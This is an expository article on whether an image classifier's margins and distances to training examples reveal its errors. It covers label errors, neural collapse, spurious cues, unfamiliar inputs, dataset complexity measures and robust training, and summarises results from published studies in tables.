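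Kalita and Singh also tested an attack designed to evade the consistency score by keeping the answer stable under the six changes. The score's AUROC fell to 0.09 for changes of up to 4 steps, but only 6% of these attacks changed the network's answer, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks. They did not test an attack designed to evade the Mahalanobis distance.

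## Which errors lie far from any boundary?

Networks make some confident errors on ordinary images, even without an attacker. Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images. The table ranks the network's predictions by softmax confidence and shows the number of errors in each part of the ranking.

| Place in the ranking | Errors | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
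| 1 to 5,000 (most trusted) | 8 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 5,001 to 7,000 | 35 | 1.8% | 5% |
| 7,001 to 8,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 8% |
| 8,001 to 9,000 | 185 | 18.5% | 26% |
| 9,001 to 10,000 | 425 | 42.5% | 60% |

The least trusted fifth of the predictions contains 86% of the errors, which fits the intuition. But 43 errors are among the 7,000 most trusted predictions, and a user who relies on confidence would accept all of them. These counts come from one network. Confident errors have different causes, and a distance is more likely to reveal some of them than others.

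### Wrong labels

Suppose a clerk mislabels a clear 4 in the test set as a 9. The model correctly outputs 4, but this counts as an error. The image lies deep among the 4s, so its margin and trust score are both high.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used data sets. They flagged test examples for which a model gave the recorded label a much lower probability than some other class. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest data sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

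| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed wrong | Share of the test set | Workers agreed on the model's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten data sets were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses any wrong label to which the model assigns a high probability.

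Wrong labels can explain a larger share of a classifier's errors when the classifier is more accurate. They could account for at most 54 of the 708 errors (8%) made by Gogulapati's network, but up to 54 of the 245 errors (22%) made by a network with 97.55% accuracy on the same images, such as Yan and Weng's.

On ImageNet the share is much larger. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, had a panel of five review all 676 apparent errors by a large vision transformer on 20,000 photographs. The panel did not count 298 of them (44%) as errors, because the prediction was right, the case was unclear or the recorded label was faulty. An earlier project had already added extra correct labels for many photographs.

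Many of these photographs show more than one thing. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe a photograph labeled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both of which are ImageNet classes. They used a computer program to sort the errors of 962 models and found that missing labels explained up to 60% of the errors counted when only the original label was accepted as correct.

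Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 ImageNet test photographs that have exact copies in the training set, always with a different label. Each one's nearest training example is therefore at distance zero and has the "wrong" class. The vision transformer matched the recorded label on 42.5% of these photographs, compared with 89.5% overall. When any valid label counted as correct, its accuracy on them rose to 93.4%.

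A wrong label doesn't always produce a confident error. Only 8 of the 5,000 most trusted predictions of Gogulapati's network were errors, so wrong labels can explain at most 8 errors in that group. The workers could not agree on any answer for 32 of the 54 wrong CIFAR-10 labels, which suggests that many of these images are ambiguous. The network may also have predicted the wrong label itself, so the prediction counted as correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce the test set's labeling mistakes more often than smaller ones, presumably because the training set contains similar mistakes.

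When wrong labels produce confident errors, they distort comparisons between confidence scores. AURC penalizes errors most heavily when they are among the most confident predictions, so giving high confidence to a correct prediction with a wrong label worsens a score's AURC.

A distance can find wrong labels if it uses the recorded label. The plain 4 has a high trust score for the class "4", but the same ratio calculated for the recorded class "9" is far below 1. Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, use a related comparison for problems with two classes:

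1. Train a network on the labels as they are, including the wrong ones, and take each image's features from the layer before the output.
2. Reduce the features to a few numbers, including the position along the line between the two class centres and positions along some random directions.
3. Fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class with a method that outliers barely affect. Repeat this for ten sets of random directions and average the results.
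4. Flag an image if its features are more than twice as likely under the other class's distribution as under that of its recorded label.

To test this, they randomly changed 5% of the labels in four sets of medical images and compared the method with confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues had used to flag examples. The table gives results for one pretrained network, averaged over three runs.

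| Images | Wrong labels caught, confident learning | Wrong labels caught, feature geometry | Share of the geometry method's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 28.9% | 90.7% | 96.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 42.3% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Retinas | 14.2% | 46.9% | 32.2% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 0% | 7.4% | 28.6% |

The ultrasound set has only 546 training images, which probably explains the poor results there. Real labeling mistakes may also be harder to find than these randomly changed labels. People mislabel ambiguous images more often than typical ones, while random changes affect both equally often.

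The method can't check new inputs after deployment because they have no recorded label. But users don't need a warning when the prediction is correct and only the label is wrong.

### Inputs inside the wrong cluster

In other cases the label is right, but the network places the input among examples of the wrong class. This can happen because of how networks arrange their training examples.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network classifies practically every training example correctly. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image collections and observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

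- The features of all training images in a class converge on the class's average, or centre.
- The centres become equally far from the overall average and from one another.
- The weights of the last layer line up with the centres.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest centre.

With ten classes, the directions from the overall average to any two class centres end up about 96 degrees apart. If each centre is at distance 1 from the overall average, any two centres are 1.49 apart, and the boundary between them lies 0.75 from each.

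If new inputs collapsed in the same way, every misclassified input would lie exactly on the centre of a wrong class. It would have the same margin as a correctly classified input, and we could not use any distance in that feature space to tell them apart.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) tests whether new inputs collapse. It distinguishes strong test collapse, in which every new input lands on the point for its most probable class, from weak test collapse, in which every new input lands on one of the class points, but possibly the wrong one. Strong collapse is practically impossible, because it would have to occur even after training on ten examples, which are too few to learn the best possible classifier. Weak collapse is possible in principle, even for a network that answers randomly on new inputs.

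Hui and colleagues measured the spread of features within each class relative to the distance between class centres. Across several network designs and five image datasets, this spread became small for training images but remained substantial for test images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the spread of test images around the nearest cluster centre didn't shrink to zero either. Test images therefore don't all fall on a few points, and errors could lie between clusters. These measurements pool all test images, so they don't show where the misclassified ones fall.

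In Gogulapati's results, misclassified test images lay farther from the centre of their predicted class than correctly classified ones, even though the network had fitted its training data almost perfectly. 700 of the 708 errors were in the less trusted half. Most errors were therefore near the edge of the wrong cluster or between clusters, and few were deep inside one.

Papyan and colleagues argue that, because the collapsed arrangement is symmetrical, a network has no tendency to confuse one pair of classes more than another. But Gogulapati's network labeled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. Those 133 mistakes make up 19% of its errors, while an even spread over the 45 pairs of classes would give each pair about 16. The arrangement of the training images is therefore a poor guide to which test images the network will confuse, and the resemblance between cats and dogs matters more.

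Unusual examples of a class may well land in the wrong cluster. After removing the faulty cases, Vasudevan and colleagues attributed 7.9% of the 378 real errors that remained to unusual examples of the true class. Peychev and colleagues show one such example, a whistle that a model labeled as perfume. If all the neighbours of such an input belong to the wrong class, as with the open-topped 9, neither the trust score nor separation indicates that the prediction may be wrong.

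But the network may have changed its answer to such an input during training. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the final network's probabilities with those of up to 30 copies saved during training. Suppose the final network gives a drawing a 95% probability of being a 4 and 5% of being a 9, while an earlier copy gave it 60% and 40%. The difference is half the sum of the two changes, or 0.35. The drawing's instability is the average of this difference over the saved copies.

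Misclassified images were more unstable on average than correctly classified ones, for a digit classifier and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues add instability to a score based on the gap between the final network's top two probabilities. The combined score beat competing methods by 1.5% to 16.6% on their measure of how early errors appear in a ranking. Some of these errors would have had small gaps anyway, so we can't tell from the improvement how many confident errors instability can reveal. The method also requires copies of the network saved during training, which someone who downloads only the final network doesn't have.

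### Misleading cues

A network can learn to use a feature that usually accompanies a class but isn't part of it. Suppose most training photographs of waterbirds show water and most photographs of landbirds show land. A network might add 1 to its score for "waterbird" because of the bird's shape and subtract 3 because of a land background. It would then give a waterbird on land a score of −2, far from the boundary at 0, and label it a landbird.

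Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five data sets with such cues. One contains chest X-rays of patients who may have fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have received treatment yet.

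Jones and colleagues divided each data set into groups by class and cue, for example waterbirds on land, and then let the network refuse its least confident predictions. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but accuracy on the worst group often didn't:

- On photographs of celebrities, where the task is to classify hair color and gender is the cue, accuracy on the worst group fell as the network refused more. In that group, a more confident prediction was more likely to be wrong.
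- On pairs of sentences, where the cue is a word such as "not", refusing half of all predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst.
- On the other three data sets, accuracy on the worst group rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

Refusing to answer when confidence is low can make a network less accurate on some groups of images. Suppose a correct prediction's score is its confidence and a wrong prediction's score is minus its confidence. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at 2 for images that fit the cue and at −0.5 for images that contradict it. If the network always answers, it is right on 97.7% of the first group and 30.9% of the second. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 1, its accuracy rises to 99.8% on the first group but falls to 17.8% on the second, because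 most of the second group's confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric distributions.

Vasudevan and colleagues' panel attributed 52 (13.8%) of the vision transformer's 378 real errors to misleading cues. The program that Peychev and colleagues wrote gives a similar figure of up to 15% for the best models on photographs of man-made objects. But the panel and the program often disagreed about which errors cues had caused. The program assigned only 7 of the panel's 52 errors to cues, along with 24 others that the panel had explained differently. Cues probably cause a sizable minority of errors on ImageNet, but it is often unclear which ones.

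Distances to training examples can make these errors look safe, because the neighbours share the cue. Vasudevan and colleagues looked up the ten nearest training images for several of the worst cue errors. The model labeled one hammer as a shovel, and all ten neighbours were shovels standing upright outdoors, like the hammer. It labeled another photograph "dishwasher" although it showed none, and eight of the ten neighbours showed cluttered dishes with no machine in view. A trust score would have supported the wrong label in both cases.

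These distances come from the features of the network before its final training on ImageNet, so the problem isn't limited to the feature space in which the classifier makes its decision. Distances from a separate network would help only if that network didn't respond to the same cue.

Jones and colleagues trained networks to perform about equally well on every group, using labels for each training example's group. Discarding the least confident predictions then raised accuracy on the rest in every group. But someone has to know the cue before they can label the groups.

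### Inputs unlike the training data

A classifier can also receive an input that resembles none of its training examples. Its confidence is then unreliable, and so are measures of where the input lies between classes.

Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks can grow more confident far from all their training data. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As an input moves farther along a straight line, each unit eventually stops switching between the two. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. The lead of the class whose score rises fastest grows without limit, so its softmax confidence approaches 100%.

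The last layer alone can produce the same effect. In the earlier three-class example, doubling the features doubles the distance to the nearest boundary and raises the softmax confidence from 99.2% to 99.995%.

The argument shows that high confidence is no evidence that an input is familiar. But pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so real images can't move without limit, and the argument doesn't show how often a network is overconfident on real unfamiliar photographs.

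The collapsed arrangement of ten classes shows which distances could help identify errors. Each class centre is 1 from the overall average, and the training images lie on their class centres.

| Position of the input | Distance to the nearest centre | Distance to the second nearest | Trust score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a class centre | 0 | 1.49 | unlimited | 0.75 |
| Halfway between two centres | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
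| At the overall average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In the direction of one centre, but three times as far out | 2 | 3.27 | 1.63 | 2.24 |

The last input is the least like the training data, yet it has three times the margin of a typical training image. The trust score can't distinguish the second input, which lies between two classes, from the third, which resembles no class. The distance to the nearest centre puts the inputs in the right order, with the last one farthest away. This is probably why the Mahalanobis distance did better in many of Jaeger and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar classes than in their tests on ordinary images.

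Two methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are based on neural collapse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) uses the observation that familiar inputs form clusters in feature space and unfamiliar ones deviate from them. *MahaVar* (2026) uses the variation among an input's distances to the different classes. In the table's arrangement, these distances vary a lot for an input on a centre, which is at distance 0 from one class and 1.49 from each of the other nine, but not for an input at the overall average, which is equally far from all ten.

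Both ideas fail if the network gives an unfamiliar input the features of a familiar one. A network that turns the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features must discard information, and training doesn't push it to keep details that don't help separate its classes. Hui and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network learns only to tell animals from objects and maps every new image to one of two points. A classifier using these features couldn't tell a frog from a horse, and if it had to name one of ten kinds of thing, it would be right at most 20% of the time.

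They found a milder version of this in experiments on real networks. They first trained networks on two broad classes, such as odd and even digits, and then retrained them to recognize the individual classes. Networks whose training features had collapsed more in the first stage were less accurate after the second.

Vasudevan and colleagues found that 14.3% of the real errors on ImageNet involved an object whose class isn't among the dataset's labels, such as a chinchilla that the model labeled a hamster. Peychev and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a photograph labeled "coral reef" showed two butterflyfish of a species that ImageNet lacks. The model output "rock beauty", a related fish. All ten of the most similar training images were rock beauties, so a comparison between classes would have supported the wrong answer. Distance could have signaled a possible error only if those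 ten images were unusually far away, which is less likely when the unfamiliar animal closely resembles a familiar one.

### Low confidence, overlap and missing data

In the bell-curve example, with class A centred at −1 and class B at +1, more data would not help at 0, where the classes are equally likely. At 6, class B has a probability of 99.999%, but inputs are about 300,000 times rarer than at 0. A classifier can be very confident there without having seen any examples nearby. If some inputs there belonged to a third class that was missing from the training set, you could not tell from the classifier's confidence.

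Kalinin (2026), in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*, separates these conditions for a different kind of network. A variational autoencoder compresses each input to a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. Kalinin's example network compresses each MNIST digit to two numbers, which give its position on a flat map. The network can generate an image from any position on the map, including positions where no real digit lies. A separate classifier then labels the image.

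Kalinin compares where the real digits lie, which digit the classifier assigns to each position, how confident it is, and how often the network would generate an image from a position compared with how often real digits fall there. These measures don't always agree. The classifier can give a confident label where there are hardly any real digits. Its confidence can also be low because the reconstructed image is blurred, even if all the digits there belong to one class.

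Kalinin calls a position on the map ambiguous if no class has a probability above 90% there, given how the classes are distributed. In his model, a rare class can end up in the narrow strip between two common ones, depending on how rare it is and how similar it is to them. An input in that strip may therefore be a clear example of the rare class. A measure that compares only the two common classes would miss this. The analysis concerns networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs, and a classifier's feature space may be arranged differently.

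The distinction affects what to do about a doubtful prediction. If training data is sparse near the input, more examples from that region help. If the classes overlap there, an additional measurement helps more, like the intangible score that made the exam results predictable. For a blurred image, taking the picture again may be enough.

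## Does a wider gap between classes make a whole classifier more reliable?

Some data sets are easier to classify than others, and one might expect the easy ones to have classes that lie far apart. Lorena, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *How Complex is your classification problem?*, survey ways to measure this from the labeled examples. Three of the measures use nearest neighbours, and all three rise as the classes mix:

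- N3 is the share of examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class.
- N2 compares two totals, the distances from each example to the nearest one in its own class and the distances to the nearest one in any other class. If the first total divided by the second is q, then N2 is q/(1 + q), which keeps it between 0 and 1.
- N1 links all the examples into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the share of examples with a direct link to another class.

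In a training set where the tops of the 4s score 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the tops of the 9s score 8, 9 and 10, every example's nearest neighbour has the same label, so N3 is 0. The distances from each example to the nearest one in its own class add up to 7, and the distances to the nearest one in the other class add up to 44, so N2 is 7/(7 + 44), or 0.14. The minimum spanning tree has one link between the classes, from 3 to 8. That link joins 2 of the 7 examples to the other class, so N1 is 2/7, or 0.29. N1 would be close to zero in a larger set with the same gap.

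The digits are an easy problem by these measures, but the model with its boundary at 3.5 still mislabels some 4s. The measures describe the examples, not the boundary an algorithm draws between them.

The measures can also make an easy problem look hard. Suppose the examples of two classes form two parallel rows 1 apart, with neighbours in each row 2 apart. A straight line separates the classes perfectly, but every example's nearest neighbour is in the other row, so N3 and N1 are both 100%. If each row had four times as many examples over the same length, N3 would fall to zero, although the gap would be the same. Lorena and colleagues note this kind of weakness for N1 and N2, which depend on how densely the examples fill each class as well as on the gap.

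Lorena and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used such measures to predict the accuracy of neural networks, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines. They call the predictions effective, and N3, N1 and N2 ranked as the most useful measures. But N3 is the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the result partly reflects that data sets that are hard for one classifier are hard for others too. N1 adds little information beyond N3, since *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems* reports a correlation of 0.96 between them.

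The best predictor also depends on the classifier. On gene-expression data, N1 and N2 did well for nearest-neighbour classifiers, while a measure of how far errors fall from a straight boundary did well for linear ones.

These measures, like kDN (the share of an input's neighbours with a different label), can't distinguish class overlap from sparse data. *The Art of Misclassification* (2025) argues that separability alone doesn't fully capture how hard a problem is, and proposes an entropy-based estimate of the highest accuracy any classifier could reach.

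### Image classes that don't touch

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the gap between classes in four image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest distances they found with the change researchers usually allow an attacker to make.

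| Images | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

After a handful of duplicates and very noisy images are removed from the last two collections, the gap between training images of different classes is at least three times the size of the usual attack in every collection.

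Yang and colleagues prove that if any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every input correctly, even after an attacker moves it by less than r. One such classifier assigns each input to the class whose region is nearest. A 4 moved by less than r is still less than r from the region of the 4s and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a 4.

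Building this classifier requires knowing the whole region of each class, including every 4 that anyone might draw. A learning algorithm has only the training examples, so it can put its boundary in the wrong place even though the gap guarantees that a good classifier exists. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinary network classified every training photograph correctly but misclassified 6.2% of the test photographs.

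The gap is also a weaker property than it sounds. At a distance of 0.212, two photographs differ by about a fifth of the full range in at least one of their 3,072 color values. Two photographs of different cats would usually differ by that much. So the result mostly shows that the collections contain almost no near-copies with different labels. The classes could still be as interleaved as the two rows.

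Networks have to separate the classes. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) follows the images of two classes through the stages of a residual network. The two groups start out mixed everywhere, are still mixed two stages later, and separate only at the third stage.

*OCCAM* (2024) repeated the measurements on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and in the feature spaces of three networks. Images of different classes were typically some distance apart there too. Among 40,000 training images from Tiny ImageNet, it found only 4 duplicates with different labels, but the search would have missed any pair with a copy outside that sample, which was less than half of the training set. Full ImageNet is not separated, because Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies with different labels.

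### Predicting a network's accuracy from its margins

For a classifier with a flat boundary, a wide margin comes with a guarantee about the error rate. Suppose every input has length at most 1 and each of n training examples lies on the correct side of the boundary, at least γ away from it. With high probability, the error rate on new inputs is at most about 1/(γ²n), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Doubling the margin lowers this bound about as much as quadrupling the number of examples, however many dimensions there are. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) proves a version for data in which some examples lie inside the margin, and shows that the form of that bound is the best possible for large training sets.

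A neural network's boundary is curved, and its features come from the same training examples that determine the margins. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* tested whether margins still predict the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the margin of every correctly classified training image at four layers, namely the pixels and three hidden layers, with the one-step formula.
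2. Divide the margins at each layer by how widely the images spread out there, so that rescaling a layer changes nothing.
3. Summarize each layer's margins in five numbers, such as the median and the quartiles.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the generalization gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers.

The table shows how much of the variation in the gap the formula explained in networks that had played no part in fitting it.

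| Networks | Number | Range of gaps | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 1 to 35 points | 90% |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 216 | 6 to 13.5 points | 81% |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 324 | 1 to 75 points | 96% |

A competing measure that used only pixel margins predicted the gap for new networks less accurately than guessing the average gap for every network. Among three networks that had all fitted their training data, those with higher test accuracy had larger hidden-layer margins, but the best network had slightly smaller pixel margins than the worst. The pixel result agrees with Mickisch and colleagues' finding that pixel margins shrink during training even as test error falls.

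These results are impressive, but the test was easier than it looks because the researchers trained each configuration two or three times, so most of the new networks shared a configuration with one used to fit the formula. A small gap between training and test accuracy also doesn't mean a network is good. Some networks in the collection have small gaps because heavy restrictions on their weights lowered their training accuracy. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary criticize the paper's use of the one-step formula, which can greatly underestimate the true distance. However, a predictor can still work with wrong distances if the errors are consistent.

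*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) also found that margins tracked test error in 100 small convolutional networks that started from random weights of different sizes. Margins have tracked it less well in tests on more varied networks.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared 40 candidate predictors of the generalization gap. Measures of sharpness, which is how quickly a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly, were relatively successful. The paper warns that a measure can correlate with the gap without being related to its cause. For example, if the wider networks in a collection have both larger margins and smaller generalization gaps, margins will predict the gap even if only width affects it.

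Mouton and Theunissen's *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) tested margins on a public collection of trained networks. Ordinary margins in input space did not generally predict which networks would do well on new data. When the search for the boundary was limited to a suitable part of the input space, margins did predict this, and they generally outperformed hidden-layer margins. The benefit of limiting the search fits Kindermans and Staats' finding that most small changes that reach a network's boundary produce images that would never occur naturally. According to *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), hidden-layer margins remain hard to compare between networks of different designs, even after correcting for scale.

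In the most recent of these comparisons, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that many widely used measures correlate only weakly with performance on new data. They tried 16 pairs, each combining a measure of sharpness with a measure of complexity. Suitable pairs explained much of the variation across a range of settings, but some failures remained.

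Within a single network, the link between margin and accuracy is much stronger. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, trained small networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with every pixel turned black or white. They then flipped pixels one at a time, choosing the most influential each time, until the network's answer changed. Correctly classified test digits needed 10.47 flips on average, and misclassified ones needed 2.30.

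De Palma and colleagues conclude that distance from the boundary is correlated with how well a network handles new data. But their experiment shows only that, within the networks they tested, misclassified images lie nearer the boundary. It doesn't compare the accuracy of networks with wide and narrow margins.

### A rare error that is close to everything

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a data set, often called Adversarial Spheres, in which the gap between the classes has the same width everywhere. Each input is a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, so a classifier only needs to check whether the point is more than 1.15 from the centre.

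They trained a network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, and it made no errors. They then started from random points on the inner sphere and searched along its surface for misclassified points. On average, the nearest error was 0.18 away, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The shape of high-dimensional spheres explains this. On an ordinary globe, about 10% of the surface lies within 6 degrees of the equator, but on a sphere in 500 dimensions, 98% does. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each of 500 coordinates typically has a size of about 1/√500, or 0.045. A random point is therefore usually close to the equator, whichever direction we call north.

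Suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the sphere. The errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a single cap around one pole. On a globe, a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of 78.5 degrees, far from most places. In 500 dimensions it reaches down to 6 degrees, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from it.

For small error rates, the greatest possible average distance is roughly z/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which the share of a bell curve's area equals the error rate. An error rate of 1% gives z = 2.33 and a distance of 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives z = 4.75 and a distance of 0.21, so cutting errors by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles the distance. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit.

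Every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer one, whether or not the network classifies it correctly, so these errors don't lie between the two classes in any useful sense. The limit depends only on the error rate and the number of dimensions, so a wider gap between the spheres would not change it.

For real images, the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error less tightly. MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. The network's boundary could therefore be much farther from most digits without its error rate falling.

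### Are robust networks more dependable?

A robust network gives the same answer when an attacker changes the input slightly, so it has wider margins. Yang and colleagues tested TRADES, a training method that produces such networks by penalizing changes in the output around each training image. The table gives accuracy on test images, using the usual attack for each collection.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet | Restricted ImageNet, attacked |
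|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| TRADES | 85.6% | 46.6% | 90.8% | 82.3% |

Which network is more reliable depends on how often someone attacks it. On CIFAR-10, the robust network makes more than twice as many errors on ordinary photographs. It makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than about 15% of its inputs. On Restricted ImageNet, where the attack is much weaker, that threshold is about 3.5%. Yang and colleagues expect attacks to be rare in practice and regard a loss of ordinary accuracy as a serious obstacle to using robust networks.

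They argue that the loss isn't inevitable, because there is a gap between the classes. The training results support this argument. On CIFAR-10, the TRADES network classified about 94% of attacked training photographs correctly, compared with 46.6% of attacked test photographs. It had learned wide margins around the images it trained on, but often not around new ones.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised test accuracy slightly, to 86.4% on ordinary photographs and 49.0% on attacked ones. On MNIST, a much easier task, a larger network trained with TRADES was as accurate as an ordinary one and classified 98.7% of attacked digits correctly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that robust classifiers that work on new data are hard to learn, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

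Widening the gap between a network's scores does not by itself make the network robust. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) derives a guarantee from the ratio of that gap to the network's sensitivity. If the top class leads by 2 and the gap can shrink by at most 4 per unit of change in the input, no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the prediction. Doubling all the scores doubles both numbers and leaves the guarantee at 0.5. The paper's training method therefore widens the gap and penalizes changes in the output when the input changes slightly.

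A robust network's remaining errors aren't necessarily easier to spot. On a ResNet-18, adversarial training left the AUROC of Yan and Weng's radius almost unchanged. Robustness to tiny pixel changes is also different from robustness to a change in image source. *Maximize margins for robust splicing detection* (2025) trained 200 detectors of spliced images, in which part of one picture has been pasted into another. Detectors that were more accurate on new images from their training source lost more accuracy on images from other sources.
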